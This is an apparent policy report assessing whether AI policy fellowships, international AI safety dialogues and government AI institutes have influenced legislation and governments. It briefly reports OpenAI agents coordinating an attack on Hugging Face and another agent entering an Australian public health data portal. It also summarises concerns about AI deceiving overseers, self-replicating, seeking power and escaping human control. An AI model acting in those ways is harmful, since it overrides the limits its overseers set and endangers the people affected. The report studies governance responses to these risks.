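There is good evidence that fellows have worked close to important decisions. Politico reported in 2023 that Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. The three senators were leading work on AI legislation with Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader. At least two fellows attended a closed Senate meeting with the heads of technology companies. Another fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI, worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal while the senator was planning a licensing system for advanced AI.

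It is much harder to show that any of the fellows changed a decision. Heinrich's office said that the senator decides his own policy, and Blumenthal's said much the same. Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy. A senator's office would probably say this even if a fellow had drafted the bill, so these statements are weak evidence that the fellows had little influence. But Congress never passed the licensing plan, so even a fellow who shaped it would not have changed the law.

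The Washington Examiner found that fellows' work matched legislation more closely on export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips to China. Horizon has profiled one fellow who worked on "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another who studied them at the agency that enforces them. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office did not respond when asked whether the fellow had helped with it. Many Republicans who worried about China favoured such controls anyway, and Congress left the bill out of that year's final defence act.

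Offices that already care about AI are probably more likely to want a fellow. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill in June 2026 that would make AI companies report dangerous capabilities and security breaches. In July he co-sponsored another that would require them to be able to shut their models down. He didn't announce that he was hiring an AI fellow until October. A later comparison of members with and without AI fellows would show Moran as more active on AI, but he supported both bills before he announced the fellowship.

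When The Chronicle of Philanthropy asked Zwetsloot for highlights from the first year, his main example was a fellow who had helped run the government's programme of free home COVID tests. He did not claim any change in AI policy. He expected much of the benefit to be long-term and rather nebulous, coming mainly from having enough people around who can answer policymakers' questions about new technology. That modest claim is probably correct, but it is very difficult to test.

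### Did the donors put extinction risk first?

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, incubated Horizon and gave almost $3 million for its first cohort in 2022. Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The grantmaker is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money. Many effective altruists believe that advanced AI could wipe out humanity.

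The AI researcher Deborah Raji argued in Politico that this focus would distract lawmakers from harms AI was already causing, such as bias, misinformation and the loss of privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written a White House plan for protecting people's rights from AI, called the long-term concerns "speculative science fiction". He also worried that Congress, with its short attention span, might deal with AI only once, in which case the issues the donors' network promoted would crowd out everything else.

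Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policy goals and did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said it had played no active role in screening, training or placing fellows, and that it also funded many people who did not particularly share its worries about catastrophe.

The record on selection does not entirely support these replies. In an August 2022 document found by Politico, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect a particular worldview. So the donor's interests probably influenced who applied at the start, even if nobody asked applicants what they believed. Later descriptions of the fellowship dropped this language.

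Fellows have worked on a wide range of subjects. According to Zwetsloot, these included technology infrastructure in Africa and auditing AI tools for equity, the kind of work the critics feared Congress would neglect. A person close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism, and a few have published essays against its more apocalyptic arguments. This is evidence against a uniform ideology, though a programme can contain dissenters and still lean one way on average. A survey of fellows' views before and after the programme would largely settle whether this one does.

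Nobody has shown that fellows caused Congress to neglect other harms. Congress did not lose interest after one attempt, since members were still introducing AI bills in 2026. The charge of science fiction is now harder to defend. The Federation of American Scientists describes how hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and another OpenAI agent got into the data portal of Australia's public health system. Neither incident came close to causing human extinction, but people who worried in 2023 about AI systems acting outside human control were worried about a real problem. That doesn't settle how much of lawmakers' time each risk deserves, or whether a donor should have a large say in that decision.

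If donors did shift Washington's priorities, fellowships were probably not their main tool. Open Philanthropy committed $97 million to CSET in two grants, and gave the RAND Corporation, another think tank, more than $15 million in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and a forthcoming White House action. He had reasons to talk up RAND's importance to his staff, and RAND says that funders do not influence its conclusions. Even so, he named decisions, which nobody has done for Horizon's fellows.

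### Did the fellowships favour large AI companies?

Open Philanthropy had extensive ties to AI companies. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. When Politico's article came out, Open Philanthropy had an official on Anthropic's board, and its former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that the AI industry was putting its own staff into Congress to write the rules, and called this a conflict of interest.

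Moskovitz replied he would give any profit from Anthropic to philanthropy, and Levine said the OpenAI grant was for safety work and not an investment. If they keep to this, neither has much to gain financially from rules that help the two companies. But a donor can still favour a company because he trusts the people who run it or thinks they are more careful than their competitors.

Critics and donors also disagreed about which companies would gain from licensing. Raji expected that only a few firms could meet the requirements and that licensing would entrench them. Levine argued that rules aimed at frontier models would burden the richest companies but not start-ups, because start-ups build less dangerous systems. The effect depends on the law's threshold, since a licence required only for the most expensive models would spare nearly every small company, while one required for any advanced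 system could shut many of them out. Raji's worry applies to some extent even to a narrow law, because a start-up that grew large enough to cross the threshold would have to meet the requirements just as it began to compete with the leaders.

There is little sign that Horizon's fellows pushed in the companies' favour. Stretton's description fits the fellow who came from OpenAI better than the programme as a whole, and Zwetsloot says that some former employees of AI companies are quite critical of them. The work on export controls threatened the sales of Nvidia, one of the largest companies in the industry. Banks's bill would have helped American AI developers buy chips ahead of foreign customers, but he could easily have wanted that for national security reasons. The financial ties justified Politico's questions, but they do not show that any fellow acted to help the companies.

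### Who the money comes from

The critics have a stronger case on disclosure. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Politico that there should be full disclosure of where fellows come from. When Politico asked what share of Horizon's funding still came from Open Philanthropy, Zwetsloot did not answer.

Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page in a database of grants, uses tax filings to count $30.1 million given to Horizon by 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. The largest was Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, which gave $11.8 million, or 39 per cent. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on money from donors, but the filings don't show which donor funded which grant. Nearly half of the recorded money therefore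 can't be traced publicly to its original donors, and the couple's real share is at least 39 per cent and could be much higher.

Horizon's policy is to refuse money from donors who appear to want specific policy outcomes. This protects fellows from donors who make demands, but a donor who thinks that experts who understand AI will generally worry about it can fund more experts and leave them alone. Horizon could truthfully say that this donor never interfered, even if he got the policy he wanted.

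### Attacks from the other side

In 2023 the critics mostly feared that fellows would help the big AI companies. Since then, some of the loudest critics of the same donors have been people who think those donors are holding the industry back. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, had accused effective altruists of funding public fear of the technology. Forlini (2026) reports in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that in September 2026 the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and one of its senior officials called the movement's ideology dangerous.

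The two complaints could both be true, since a rule can slow the whole industry and still protect its leaders. But the administration that most wanted to spare AI companies from regulation was attacking the movement behind much of Horizon's money, which makes it less likely that the fellowships are simply a tool of those companies.

The attacks could harm the fellowships even if the charges are unfair. Cyrus Eaton never controlled what the Pugwash scientists discussed, but his reputation threatened their standing in Washington until they stopped taking his money. Horizon has some protection because its fellows have worked for both parties. The Washington Examiner counted nine in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The conservative Heritage Foundation has also taken fellows, and Horizon has alumni in the Department of War itself. But an agency can stop accepting fellows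 at any time, without proving that a donor influenced them.

If the government paid the fellows, no donor would be involved. The federal personnel office already runs Tech Force, which brings technologists into agencies for limited tours, and the White House has told the office to create a reserve of vetted outside AI experts. Recruits to both programs would answer only to the government, which could also choose people unlikely to question its policy. Zwetsloot himself has said that fellowships are too small to meet the need and that government should have this expertise permanently in-house.

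## Have international AI safety dialogues and institutes influenced governments?

Most AI policy fellowships stay inside one country, but scientists' dialogues and the network of government AI institutes connect people across borders. The clearest effect has been in China, where scientists who took part in dialogues helped create a national AI safety body. Chinese official documents now discuss losing control of AI, though the dialogues may not be the reason. The dialogues probably played only a small part in the 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on nuclear weapons. The institutes have developed shared ways of testing AI models, but the British and American institutes and the network have all dropped the word "safety" from their names.

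### A Pugwash for AI

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are the closest thing AI has to the early Pugwash conferences. Four computer scientists convened the first one near Oxford in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio from Montreal, Stuart Russell from Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Later dialogues took place in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. Participants signed a public statement at each dialogue.

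In Beijing in March 2024, participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) proposed "red lines" for developers, under which nobody should build AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, help people make weapons of mass destruction, or carry out cyberattacks. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), issued in Venice that September, asked governments to prepare together for AI emergencies and to fund research on checking developers' safety claims. The Shanghai statement of July 2025 dealt with AI systems that deceive the people overseeing them. The most recent statement, the London Declaration of April 2026, warned that within a year people with little technical skill would have some of the cyberattack abilities of states, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI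 leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

Most signatories on the lists published by IDAIS are academics, but some have official roles. The head of Singapore's AI safety institute signed twice. The chair of the European committee that writes technical standards for the AI Act signed in Venice, and two staff members of a research academy under China's industry ministry signed in Shanghai. The scientists also presented the Beijing and Shanghai statements to senior Chinese officials. IDAIS reports that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm", but this is weak evidence of influence because officials can express enthusiasm without committing to anything.

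### Following the words into Chinese documents

The best place to look for the dialogues' influence is China's AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, a standards committee under the country's internet regulator, published it in September 2024 and revised it a year later.

The first version already covered extreme risks. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* notes that this version mentioned AI helping people obtain knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons, and AI becoming self-aware and escaping human control. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* also lists AI copying itself and seeking power among the ways this might happen.

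The second version proposed more countermeasures. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that a new appendix of principles begins with human control. The drafters want people to keep the final decision at critical stages, and they suggest circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. They also want developers to exclude sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from training.

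Sheehan and Singer think the drafters were writing mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and companies. The regulator released the second version during a domestic cybersecurity week, although it could have waited a week for the United Nations General Assembly. This timing makes it less likely that the new language was meant only to impress foreigners.

Self-replication and power-seeking are unusual enough to be useful evidence, and both were among the Beijing red lines six months before the first version. But the drafters could have found such ideas elsewhere. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes a 2023 paper's list of dangerous capabilities, which includes deception and "self-proliferation". The overlap is fairly good evidence that ideas from international research on AI risk reached a Chinese standards committee, but it doesn't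 show that they came through IDAIS.

The general idea of human control is older than the dialogues. In 2019 Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, led work on principles for safe and controllable AI. In 2021 an advisory body to China's science ministry, chaired by the Tsinghua policy scholar Xue Lan, called for AI to remain under human control at all times. Fu and Xue both later signed IDAIS statements, but they did not need IDAIS to persuade them of the general idea. It may have given them more detailed arguments and some well-known foreign allies.

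The phrase "global public good" seems to have travelled in the opposite direction, from a Chinese paper to the Venice statement. Xue was the lead drafter of the paper, which applied the phrase to AI safety in July 2024, two months before the statement did. According to the Quincy Institute's *China's Evolving Strategy for International Science and Technology Cooperation*, Xi told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI itself should be a global public good, and argued against exclusive technological blocs. The scientists had asked governments to cooperate on preventing disasters, but Xi's version is mainly about access to the technology.

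Concern about losing control of AI has also spread beyond IDAIS participants. Zheng Nanning briefed China's Politburo on AI in April 2025 and three months later warned publicly that people could lose control of self-improving AI, as AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* reports. Zheng signed none of the first four IDAIS statements. Chinese officials would therefore probably have started writing about loss of control by 2025 even without the dialogues, though perhaps a little later and in less detail than they did.

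The framework is not binding. China's binding rules on AI have mostly covered political content, and the first standards to follow from the framework covered labelling AI-generated material. The committee began work on a standard for grading AI risks ten days after it published the framework's second version. A Chinese requirement that developers test whether people could lose control of their models would be much stronger evidence that the norm had taken hold.

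### How China got its own institute

The dialogues and summits had a more visible effect on Chinese institutions. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes this effect, drawing on dozens of interviews. In November 2023, Chinese scientists and officials attended the summit at Bletchley Park in England where Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes. During an AI safety panel at a Beijing conference the next June, several Chinese panellists responded to comments from a fellow panellist, the American physicist Max Tegmark, by saying they would like a Chinese institute. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role.

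The result was the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of existing universities and research centres that debuted in Paris in February 2025. Yao, Xue and Fu were among the people behind it, along with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who has also signed IDAIS statements.

The association is good evidence of foreign influence, because China is very unlikely to have founded a counterpart to foreign safety institutes if none had existed. The kind of influence is less clear. Yao seems sincerely worried. He told a large conference in Shanghai in 2024 that AI would eliminate humanity "if we don't do anything". But Singer and colleagues think the government backed the association mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions. China appears to have signed the nuclear test ban for a similar reason, concern for its reputation abroad.

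The association's work fits this explanation. Its main job is to represent China abroad, and it also advises the government. It does not test frontier models itself, although some of its members do. Singer and colleagues cautiously suggest that a speech by Xi may show the association's influence on the leadership, but other advisers were giving similar warnings.

Chinese hosts can also use the dialogue for their own purposes. Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who signed the Shanghai statement, led the programme behind the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). The report discusses catastrophic risks at length, but it also criticises export controls and calls for a system centred on the United Nations, both familiar Chinese government positions. All the institutions in the writing group were Chinese, but having a foreign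 co-leader makes the whole document look more international.

### Fewer traces in the West

There is less evidence that IDAIS affected Western governments. Biden signed his main executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, the day before the first IDAIS statement came out. Governments at Bletchley acknowledged the risk of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" the day after the statement, too soon for the scientists to have changed much. European negotiators had settled the main terms of the AI Act three months before the Beijing red lines.

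Western participants also had more direct ways to reach their governments than dialogues with Chinese scientists. After the Bletchley summit, for example, Britain asked Bengio to lead an international scientific report on AI safety.

Singapore's government has worked more closely with the IDAIS group. All four of the group's founders sat on the steering committee of Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), along with an official from Singapore's media and technology regulator. The principles in this technical document include human oversight and the ability to interrupt an AI system. It is on the government institute's website but is not law.

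### Eleven rounds of talks on military AI

On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House summary reprinted by Blätter. Some American and Chinese experts had agreed on this earlier.

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and a security centre at Tsinghua University had been holding unofficial talks on military AI since October 2019. Fu Ying helped start them, and Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden until 2023, later led the American side. The two sides met in third countries, or by video during the pandemic, and published nothing about the talks for the first few years.

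Participants said in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) that before the early rounds of talks, each side wrote memos on how military AI could fail. Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue, thought the memos were especially useful. If American officers believe their Chinese counterparts don't understand the dangers, they may expect China to rush and feel they must rush too. A competent Chinese memo on the dangers weakens the case for rushing.

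The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider wrote crisis scenarios that typically began with an accident and didn't reveal which country was which. At some meetings, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. The two sides also compiled a glossary of how each government defined terms such as "autonomous weapons systems", without requiring them to agree.

By April 2024 the participants agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The American and Chinese presidents endorsed this view in a statement seven months later. Kahl said in January 2025 that the group was proud of this, but he did not claim that the group had caused the statement. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helped to pay for the talks, seemed to credit the glossary for it. Xiao Qian, one of the Chinese organisers, said that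 tensions between the two countries had limited what the group achieved.

### Why the presidents agreed

The American government was already pursuing the same goal. A year earlier, Breaking Defense (2023) quoted a China expert as saying that the White House wanted to discuss limits on AI in nuclear command. The Japan Times (2024) reported that in May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to match American, British and French commitments to keep humans in charge. Chinese leaders could have heard the whole proposal from American diplomats.

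Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says the sentence took more than a year to negotiate. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) writes that Chinese officials tend to distrust American proposals for reducing risk, and that Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere. By agreeing, China would show that it differed from Russia. Sullivan calls unofficial talks valuable but gives them no credit for the statement. He has some reason to emphasise his own diplomats' work, just as Kahl and Forrest have reason to emphasise the dialogue.

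The unofficial talks may have eased the distrust. A Chinese expert who had spent five years discussing accidents with Americans could have told the foreign ministry that the proposal was probably not a trick. But only China's leadership could decide to differ from Russia. Other experts were also meeting, including a group that discussed AI and nuclear command in Thailand in 2024 (DefenseScoop, 2024). So even if unofficial talks helped, it would be hard to say which ones.

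The Biden administration would probably have obtained the statement without the Brookings talks, though perhaps later. The case that the talks made a difference is weaker than it is for the scientists who discussed missile defence in the 1960s, who had to convince Soviet colleagues of an idea that seemed absurd in Moscow. By contrast, one of the experts who spoke to Breaking Defense thought that "even the craziest dictator" would probably agree not to let AI control nuclear weapons.

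The statement was also narrow, covering the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the warnings and advice on which a leader might base that decision. A human could still make the final choice and get it wrong because an AI system had falsely reported an incoming attack. The statement included no way to check compliance. In April 2025, Sandia's *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* still listed official talks on military AI as something the two governments could start. Sullivan thought the statement mattered mostly because it showed that the two countries could manage a risk together while competing.

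### Government testers compare methods

The AI safety institutes differ from the dialogues because their staff work for governments. Ten members formed an international network in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China is not a member.

The network's members have run several tests together. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, in which members tried the same kinds of test on a large open model from Meta. In 2025 members tested AI agents for problems such as leaking sensitive information. The British and American institutes also jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Britain agreed in 2024 to explore staff exchanges with the United States and secondments with Canada, but there is little public record of how many people have moved.

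Testers need to agree on methods because small choices can change the result. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of completing a dangerous task each time it tries. An institute that gives it one attempt will usually see it fail. Another that gives it ten attempts has an 89 per cent chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89, if the attempts are independent). The two governments could then disagree about whether the model is dangerous only because their institutes tested it differently.

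In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance on good practice. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guidance covers how to choose tests, record results, make scores comparable and find the upper limit of a model's abilities. The guidance is voluntary and meant for outside testers as well as governments.

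### The word "safety" disappears

Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute would focus on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and no longer deal with bias or freedom of speech. In June, the American institute, which had been set up to reduce the risks of AI, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new duties included assessing foreign AI systems and opposing foreign rules that the administration considered burdensome to American companies.

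*Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) notes that the 2025 summit in Paris replaced "AI Safety" with "AI Action", and that many attendees thought it was more like a trade show. In December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator.

In their founding mission statement, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) said they wanted to advance AI safety and minimise harm. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, which announced the network's new name, discusses trust, jobs and AI adoption but does not mention risk.

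The practical damage was smaller than the new names suggest. The British institute still tests models for dangerous capabilities and studies loss of control, and the United States was still a member of the network in July 2026. The greater loss was in the principles the institutes stood for. A country can accurately measure how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon and still let the company release it. The network's members increasingly agree on how to test models, but the new name and guidance do not commit them to any view on what should happen when a model fails a test.

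### Copying an institute is easier than copying its purpose

By February 2025, ten jurisdictions had launched AI safety institutes or similar bodies. Many governments seem to have been mimicking the first two, in Johnston's sense of copying others before working out what they want. Singer and colleagues point out that when France and India announced their institutes in January 2025, neither mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control. Like Canada, both spread the work among existing organisations. By contrast, China's association kept the original concern with catastrophe but left out the testing.

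The existence of an institute is therefore weak evidence that a government has accepted a norm. Better evidence is whether the institute tests powerful models, whether it sees them before release, and whether anyone has to act on the results. Even the British institute, one of the strongest, has said that its tests cannot certify a model as safe. Scholefield and colleagues want a treaty that would let a network of institutes pause the development of dangerous models. No government has given the present network anything like that power.

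An institute founded to imitate others can still do useful work. By July 2026, the French institute had published advice that testers with little time or money should start by asking which decision a test will inform and what result would change it. Singapore's institute had written about testing whole AI systems as well as the models inside them, and Canada's had written about which results are too dangerous to publish. A government that founded an institute mainly to keep up with its neighbours now employs people who think about these questions and meet others who do. They may eventually persuade their ministers, but there is little evidence so far that they have.

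### A cheap way to look responsible?

A cynic would say that governments like dialogues and institutes because these let them look responsible without giving anything up. An official can condemn AI-launched nuclear war or praise red lines without slowing any company. Dong Ting, who took part in the Brookings talks, sees a "profound paradox" in conference after conference identifying the same risks (Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*).

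The pledges that companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit support this view. According to a tracker cited in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), after the deadline six firms had fully met their commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. The governments that hosted the summit had already received the credit. Many governments also have priorities other than safety. Brookings reports that in consultations before a 2026 United Nations meeting, governments were the only group to put building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

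The network finished its first guidance seven months after it dropped "safety" from its name, and its members are now working on tests for AI agents. Defenders of the institutes can argue from this that technical work lasts longer than political slogans, but the work may have survived because it cost little and was also useful to governments that wanted to promote AI. American and Chinese nuclear laboratories did valuable technical work together in the 1990s, but it ended within months once politicians in Washington turned against it, and the AI network has not yet faced that kind of hostility.

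The American government became more worried about AI in 2026, but dialogue doesn't seem to have been the reason. Chesterman links the change to fears about cybersecurity after Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model whose hacking ability prompted the White House's directives on AI security. If shocks like this move governments, the institutes may matter most for having testers and methods ready when leaders want them.

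By mid-2026, the United States and China were preparing for new official talks on AI safety. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that neither government has a single institution that can test models, coordinate diplomacy and exercise authority over national security. China's association, which was built to talk to foreigners, does not test models. The American centre can, but its main partners are in a network that China does not belong to. In July 2026, China launched its own AI cooperation organisation, aimed mainly at developing countries.

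## Which programme designs could bring frontier AI risk into other governments' policy work?

The United States and China are preparing to talk about AI safety, but most countries have no frontier AI company and few officials who understand the risks. A foundation that wants more officials to understand them could copy the programmes that spread arms control ideas abroad. Some would suit AI badly, because AI differs from nuclear weapons in who builds it, who profits from it and how fast it changes. The most promising options are probably programmes for officials who already work on AI, and joint tests of AI models by several governments. Local research centres and summer schools can reach more people and last longer, but they may work too slowly.

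### Four differences from nuclear arms control

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz found the comparison useful even where it fails, because working out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also instructive.

Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, but private companies lead the development of AI and keep much of what they know secret. In 2026 METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports METR's estimate that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR judged that faster growth in computing power could not explain the change, but the public version of its report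 omits the specific evidence for this, so an official in Jakarta, for example, cannot check the judgement.

A university computer scientist at an AI dialogue may know less about the newest models than a junior employee of the company that made them. The Americans who went to Moscow in 1967 did not have this problem. Jack Ruina, for example, knew from his Pentagon work how well missile defences worked. To avoid it, an AI programme needs either company scientists among its teachers or a host institution that sees models before release. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reached a similar conclusion after a workshop that OpenAI hosted with the University of California, Berkeley. It also notes that companies are often willing to share safety research, because they can separate it from research on making models more capable. But company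 staff have an interest in what foreign governments decide, so they shouldn't choose the fellows or write the syllabus.

AI experts also still disagree about whether a catastrophe is likely at all, whereas after 1945 nobody had to argue that an atomic bomb could destroy a city, and scientists could concentrate on how to stop anyone from using one. A fellow who hears only one side will meet a colleague at home who has read the other. She will be better prepared if the programme has taught her to judge the evidence and concentrates on norms that make sense under several views. Reporting serious incidents, for example, is useful both to someone who fears that AI will escape human control and to someone who worries mainly about hackers.

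The third difference is commercial gain. Many governments now expect AI to make their countries rich, which they did not expect of missile defence, so a foreigner who recommends caution can easily sound like a competitor. Hatz describes a nuclear precedent for this suspicion. The Soviet Union rejected the American Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activities, apparently because the plan looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance.

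A programme on AI should therefore reach economic and technology ministries as well as diplomats, and offer them something they already want. Wolfgang Panofsky got a hearing in Beijing because he could help to build a particle collider. An AI programme could teach officials to check the AI systems their government buys, or to protect its hospitals from automated hacking. Either skill would require them to learn what frontier models can do.

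### How long does a programme have?

Nuclear arsenals changed over decades, so young people such as Alexander Yakovlev had time to reach senior posts. Frontier AI may change too fast to give a junior fellow who starts in 2027 even ten years to do the same.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. "Superhuman" here means roughly that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The paper also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If these forecasts are right, nearly everyone who will advise a minister on the first big decisions about such AI already works in or near government, so a fellowship for recent graduates would not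 reach them.

The forecast depends more on METR's report about Anthropic than on any other evidence. When METR varied its assumptions, its estimate of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and the low end implies hardly any acceleration. The forecasters, at the AI Futures Project, have also erred in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in the group's best-known scenario, and later raised the figure to 75 per cent. But in August 2026 even the group's fastest model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of the acceleration the group inferred in November. Most other forecasters have also underestimated recent progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, who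 have the best records of predicting world events, had underestimated AI the most.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will adapt more slowly, and that this will determine how fast AI's effects are felt. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents produced. If their view of institutions is right, governments will still be writing important rules for AI in 2040, and someone who attends a summer school in 2027 could draft some of them.

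Experienced officials are worth recruiting under either forecast, because they can act now. Recruiting junior fellows relies on important decisions remaining open for ten years or more. They could remain open even if AI research speeds up as Lifland and colleagues expect. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause and governments then to reach an international agreement, which would need informed officials in many countries for years.

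### Putting expertise inside ministries

A specialist placed in a foreign ministry already knows the subject, so the foundation placing her does not have to persuade her of anything, and within months she could be briefing negotiators and explaining other countries' test results. Placing her is difficult because many governments would accept only their own citizens, and some forbid officials to take foreign money. The foundation would usually have to support local experts through a university or persuade the ministry to pay. At Horizon's rate for experienced fellows, ten placements would cost $1.3 million a year in salaries alone, though local salaries would be much lower in most countries.

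Li Bin is the best precedent. He could help China's negotiators in Geneva immediately because he already knew their work, though he arrived too late to affect much. This design is also the most vulnerable to capture, or at least to credible accusations of it, because a foreign donor may be paying someone who drafts advice to a government. Foreign ministries negotiate statements but rarely regulate companies, so a specialist there may improve a country's diplomacy without affecting its laws.

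An AI safety institute could instead host officials from other countries for three to six months. A mid-career official from a technology ministry is already in the right post and could use what she learned when she returns to drafting rules. If her ministry keeps paying her salary, the host needs to cover only housing and its own staff's time. The experiments in Brazil and Pakistan suggest that officials can change their minds when they see good evidence, though none of the experiments involved a long stay abroad. The closest precedent in form is American training for foreign military officers, who also return to existing careers. That training may be linked to coups, and hosts of AI programmes would likewise be unable to control how visitors use what they learn.

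An institute that works with intelligence agencies is unlikely to show a visiting foreign official an unreleased model or the details of a test for biological weapons. She could still learn most of the methods by testing models that anyone can download. The visit would probably achieve more if she brought a real task, such as her ministry's unfinished rules for reporting AI incidents, and worked on it with people who had handled such reports. Hosts should also invite two colleagues from the same ministry where they can, so that neither has to defend an unfamiliar idea alone.

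### Testing models together

When national teams test a model together, no government has to rely on another's word about what the model did. The best precedent is the joint measurement of nuclear tests in 1988, which helped settle a long US-Soviet dispute over how to verify compliance with a treaty.

AI testers don't have measurements nearly as good as those of arms inspectors. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so experts developed equipment that told them apart by the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable instrument can show whether an AI model will behave dangerously, and researchers who study models' internals have not yet found methods that all experts accept.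 A joint test can therefore show what a model did in the test, but not everything it might do later. This is a reason to work on methods together before two governments need to agree about a particular model.

The network of AI institutes already runs joint tests, so adding a country might take a year or so. Adding a rival such as China would be much harder. Shoker and colleagues point out that governments dislike revealing what their models can do, but the researchers still list joint exercises in attacking a model to find its weaknesses among the measures worth trying. Hatz cites research on nuclear safety cooperation that found more complex technologies required more trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Rivals could start with openly available models and with tests whose results would not help anyone build a weapon.

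Governments do the work in joint testing, so donors have little control, but companies that supply unreleased models may set conditions. The main weakness of joint testing is that ministers can ignore a result even when the testers agree on it. Each team could reduce this problem by writing down beforehand what result would lead it to recommend delaying a model's release. Ministers might still reject the recommendation, but they would have to explain why.

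### Research centres that outlast the donor

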